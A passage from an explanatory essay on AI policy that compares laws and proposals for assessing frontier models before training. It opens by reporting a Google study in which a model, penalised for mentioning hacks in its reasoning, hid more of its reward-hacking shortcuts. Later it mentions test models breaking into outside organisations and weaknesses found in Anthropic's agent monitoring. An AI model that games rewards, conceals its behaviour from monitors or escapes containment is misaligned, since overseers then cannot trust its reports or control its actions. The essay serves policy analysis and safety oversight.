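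*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's report. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them rose from 112 to about 459. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

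A tester who saw only the finished model could easily have mistaken the fault for an improvement, because the model's reasoning would have contained fewer references to cheating. More testing time might not have corrected that impression. Google could see the problem because it had records from the start and end of the run, and a second run for comparison. The fault also weakens any safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

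Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures are not measurements of Argon itself. They also don't show that anyone caught the fault during the run. Google can still use the finding to set up its next training run, before there is a new model to test.

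## Laws and proposals on assessment before training

Of the AI laws now in force in California and the European Union, none requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. They differ, however, in when a developer first has to do something:

| Law or agreement | Status | Earliest duty | When the main assessment is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety protocol, security and a means of shutdown, before training | Before any use beyond training and testing |
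| US executive order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Report on planned training | No date; developers had to share results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Fines possible since August 2026 | Notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a size threshold | Before the model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework | By release, with separate summaries on internal use |
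| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | None in law | Left to companies' own controls and audits |

### California's two attempts

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the company would test for "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

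These were mostly duties to address risks. The developer had to assess the model itself only later, before using it for anything beyond training and testing. The first draft also asked developers to decide, before training, whether they could rule out hazardous abilities in the planned model. Developers that could do so would have been exempt from most of the other duties. They could have met that test fairly easily for a model clearly weaker than existing safe ones, but rarely for a new leading model, because no one can forecast dangerous abilities well. Lawmakers dropped this requirement during 2024.

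Opponents said the bill regulated a general technology instead of harmful uses of it, and would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models that others might misuse. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. Anthropic at first objected to the state acting against companies before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

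Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in high-risk settings. The first objection is a fair criticism of the threshold but not of acting before training, because security against theft also needs to be in place before a small dangerous model exists.

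Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days
- publish a report no later than the day they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played
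- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury

A company becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, but it doesn't have to report anything then. Suppose it starts a run in January, gives its staff the model in May and releases it in September. During the summer, the state might receive a summary of the risks from internal use, and the public would get a report on the model in September. Neither the state nor the public would necessarily learn what the company had expected in January.

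*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by letting companies design their own safety practices and having the government check what they claim. That is a reasonable first step, but lawmakers will learn little about decisions made before training from a law that collects evidence mostly from finished models.

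Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified under that heading.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents within 72 hours. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois's law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they are complying with it. California has no such requirement. An Illinois auditor could find a company at fault for not assessing a model before training only if the company had promised to do so.

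### Notice and testing in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training starts. If a company decided on 1 March to begin a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 May, it would arguably have to notify the Commission by 15 March.

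The notice concerns the model's size and doesn't have to include an assessment of its dangers. When it gives notice, a developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the model doesn't exist yet, the developer would have to base that argument on a forecast.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means.

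Signatories must finalize a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. In the example above, the framework would be due by 12 April, more than two weeks before training. It describes the company's general process rather than the planned model, but it must include an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has already built. Neither California law required such an estimate.

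During development, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, computing power, stage of development or the number of people with access. Because signatories choose these points but must justify them, the rule is stricter than testing "as appropriate" but looser than the fixed intervals that Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used. Signatories should continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

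The full assessment comes before the model goes on the market, normally with independent outside evaluators, and the company sends its report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. The code suggests 20 working days would be enough for most tests. OpenAI reportedly gave some testers less than a week with o3.

### Does the EU law cover research?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but it also requires developers to assess systemic risks that arise from development. One way to reconcile these rules is that a company that sells a model in Europe must be able to show that it managed the risks throughout the model's life, but the Act doesn't cover models that never reach the market. Under that reading, the most dangerous internal models might face the fewest obligations.

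The Commission is now examining how far the exemption extends, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

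In a second round of questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. 黃 (2026) says in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, a Taiwanese report, that the last replies arrived on 24 November and that the Commission would not disclose the number of incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not found either company in breach.

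Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. 黃 also reports that an unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act at the testing stage, but could act once a model had escaped and affected the European market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research.

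Scannell's reading of the exemption is more straightforward. The Act excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is hard to describe as one. Most of the agents' activity also came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, which complicates the case against the company.

If the official's view prevails, the law would apply to development only after something had gone wrong. A company could neglect its risk assessment for years without consequence as long as its models stayed contained. The threat of a fine might still persuade it to assess risks earlier, but the Commission would have no power to ask for the assessment before training.

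### Two approaches in Washington

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned or ongoing training of models above 10^26 operations, the security around them, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* described the order as part of a wider move towards evaluating risks before release. The order did not require companies to get government approval or to forecast what a model would be able to do. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

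Trump's own administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. Amodei says the accord favours steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside companies.

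A board or auditor could use these powers to examine a training run before it starts, and an evaluator already on site could easily ask for the forecast. But the accord leaves this to the companies. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

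### From notification to approval

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a path from notifying the government of planned training runs, to submitting a safety case, to obtaining approval. Governments would enforce it by letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Independent assessors could comment on each safety case, and the government could halt a run that a company had not declared. Auditors could look for hidden runs by sending a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for undeclared training, and the auditor would learn nothing else about the work.

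Belfield's scheme applies only to training runs above a threshold of computing power. He concedes that regulating abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training, whereas they know the size of a run in advance. A threshold also exempts smaller companies. He expected few firms to train frontier models, and each to do so only once or twice a year.

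He acknowledges that the case would weaken if better methods reduced the need for computing power. This has partly happened, since much of the recent gain in ability comes from reinforcement learning on existing models. A regulator that approved only large pre-training runs might approve the base model but have no power over the long rounds of reinforcement learning that made it dangerous. Counting all training towards the threshold, as SB 53 does, would help, but a regulator would still have to decide how much further training required new approval.

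### Amodei's legislation

In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would have let the government block the release of any model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

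They had a point, because a standard of imminent harm works poorly for training. A half-trained or planned model almost never poses an imminent threat to life, even if it would be very dangerous when finished.

Amodei's November essay goes much further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his proposals:

- Companies would complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally.
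- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block releases, internal use and training that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model could not help improve its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry.

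For the last of these, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A company whose model reached a threshold could continue only if its safety and security had kept pace. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), an investor's newsletter, calls this combination of thresholds and blocking powers close to "a license to train".

The comparison with licensing is useful, but a company needs the government's agreement to start training under a licence, while under Amodei's plan it could apparently start unless the government objected. If the assessment is due on the day training begins, the agency will read it while the run is under way. The agency could still stop the run, but the company would already have spent some of the money and would have a partly trained model that could be stolen. If the assessment were due a month earlier, the agency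 could use the same power to stop the run before it began.

The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would come between one model and the next. During Anthropic's 14-day version, staff may still use the new model for safety and security work, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). But a wait alone doesn't require anyone to act on what the safety teams find, so it would work best if it could end only after a satisfactory assessment.

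California lawmakers introduced a stricter version, SB 27, in December 2026. From April 2027, it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research and development, and it would make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it because they expect it to slow AI development. The cap would address risk without requiring an assessment, since it would apply however safe a planned model looked.

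The prospects for a federal law are uncertain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they passed.

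### OpenAI's shared checks

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the day Amodei's essay appeared. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to raise the limits as safety improves. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

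OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is a way of expressing the loss that developers already forecast:

perplexity = e^L

L is the model's average loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. A loss of 1.21 gives a perplexity of about 3.35, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.35 equally likely tokens.

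One advantage of a perplexity threshold is that a developer could probably tell before training whether a planned run was likely to cross it. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. But average loss is a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability, and reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to agree on a common test text and unit before they could compare scores. OpenAI proposes using other tests too, and detecting danger would depend mainly on those.

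The proposed check before each threshold would be a limit if someone enforced it. Downes (2026) is therefore too harsh in *People must remain in control of the future*, which dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But OpenAI names no enforcer and no role for government, as Parekh observes. OpenAI argues for shared rules because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The same pressure would tempt any company to leave a voluntary scheme when complying became expensive.

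### Evaluators inside companies

An outside tester who receives a finished model can't see how the company decided to build it. Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work. Regulators already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

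METR ran the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that developers be able to remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. Under their proposal, evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

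Their paper focuses on how companies use AI internally and mentions compliance with future pacing commitments only as a possible extension. Yet the method seems well suited to decisions before training, because the evidence for those decisions consists of plans, forecasts and arguments among staff. An evaluator could establish whether a forecast existed, when someone wrote it and whether it influenced the decision. The published system cards don't contain enough information to establish this. However, the evaluator could not stop a training run and would depend on the company for access unless a law guaranteed it.

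Companies have legitimate worries that evaluators may see trade secrets and will take up safety staff's time. Vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away and requiring a delay before they can join a competitor would reduce the risk to trade secrets. Banks accept similar arrangements, but bank examiners work for a public authority with power over the bank, and METR has no such power over Anthropic.

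### Should developers need approval before training?

The main argument for requiring approval before training is METR's point that training is hard to reverse, because thieves can steal the weights and the developer will be reluctant to delete them.

Opponents reply that the risk lies in how people use a model. They say the same system might help one person design a vaccine and another a weapon, and that a model that never leaves a secure computer harms nobody. OpenAI's breach gives supporters of early approval some evidence, because no customer was involved. But the damage came from weak containment and slow monitoring during tests, so a permit for pre-training would have prevented it only if the regulator had also examined how the company planned to test the model. The case for early approval is stronger for preventing theft, because a regulator can inspect a computing cluster before it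 holds a valuable model.

US policy on pathogen research is a partial precedent for assessing AI models before training. It has required institutions to review certain government-funded experiments before scientists carry them out, because a dangerous virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone deciding to use it. These reviews are easier than assessing an AI model in advance, because reviewers usually know which trait an experiment might produce. AI developers train a model to be better at almost everything, so it may gain a dangerous ability that nobody intended.

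The most serious objection is that the evidence a regulator needs does not exist before training. An agency might approve runs because their paperwork was well written, or refuse harmless runs because nobody could prove them safe. It would also need experts who could tell harmless runs from dangerous ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's June 2026 framework for federal regulation. It argues that the obligations in the framework have to be met in order, and that some depend on earlier steps nobody has taken yet.

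Under the traditional American procedure for nuclear power, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. The regulator can approve construction based on a preliminary design and leave some safety questions open, provided that the company resolves them before the reactor runs. Before training, a similar procedure for AI might require adequate security, a rough upper bound on the planned model's abilities and a schedule of tests. The decision on internal use or release would wait for results from the model itself.

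Opponents can fairly object that engineers can use physics to calculate how a reactor will behave, while a predicted limit on a model's abilities can prove wrong when someone finds a better training method. This is a reason to require tests during the training run, with the power to stop it, rather than rely on the permit alone. Opponents can also object that American nuclear licensing has been slow and expensive. This is harder to answer, because an agency that officials blame for every accident and nobody praises for a useful model will tend to delay approvals.

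Approval may also favour established companies. If a safety case costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to a run costing $1 billion but 5% to one costing $100 million. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some critics suspect Anthropic's warnings serve its business interests. Supporters answer that high thresholds exempt small developers, and that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. But a company about to cross the threshold for the first time would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have no earlier model at that level to offer as evidence, whereas its larger competitors would have several. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by letting newcomers rely on published tests of comparable models, as G42 does.

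American or European rules do not bind developers elsewhere. One reason Amodei gives for opposing a pause is that authoritarian states could build AI first. According to Parekh, he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. On that estimate, a 90-day delay that American companies could not make up would reduce the lead by between a quarter and a half. He would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better security for weights and methods.

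Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and fewer advances to steal. This is plausible for companies that learn much from American models, but the effect would shrink as Chinese developers improved their own methods. Export controls wouldn't help against a rival that already had enough chips.

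The burden of approval also depends on how much it delays development. A 60-day review need not delay a training run if the company files its plan 60 days before the run, and companies already allocate their computing power in advance. However, they often change their training methods late, and if they had to resubmit every change to the regulator, they would soon lose the time they had saved by filing early.
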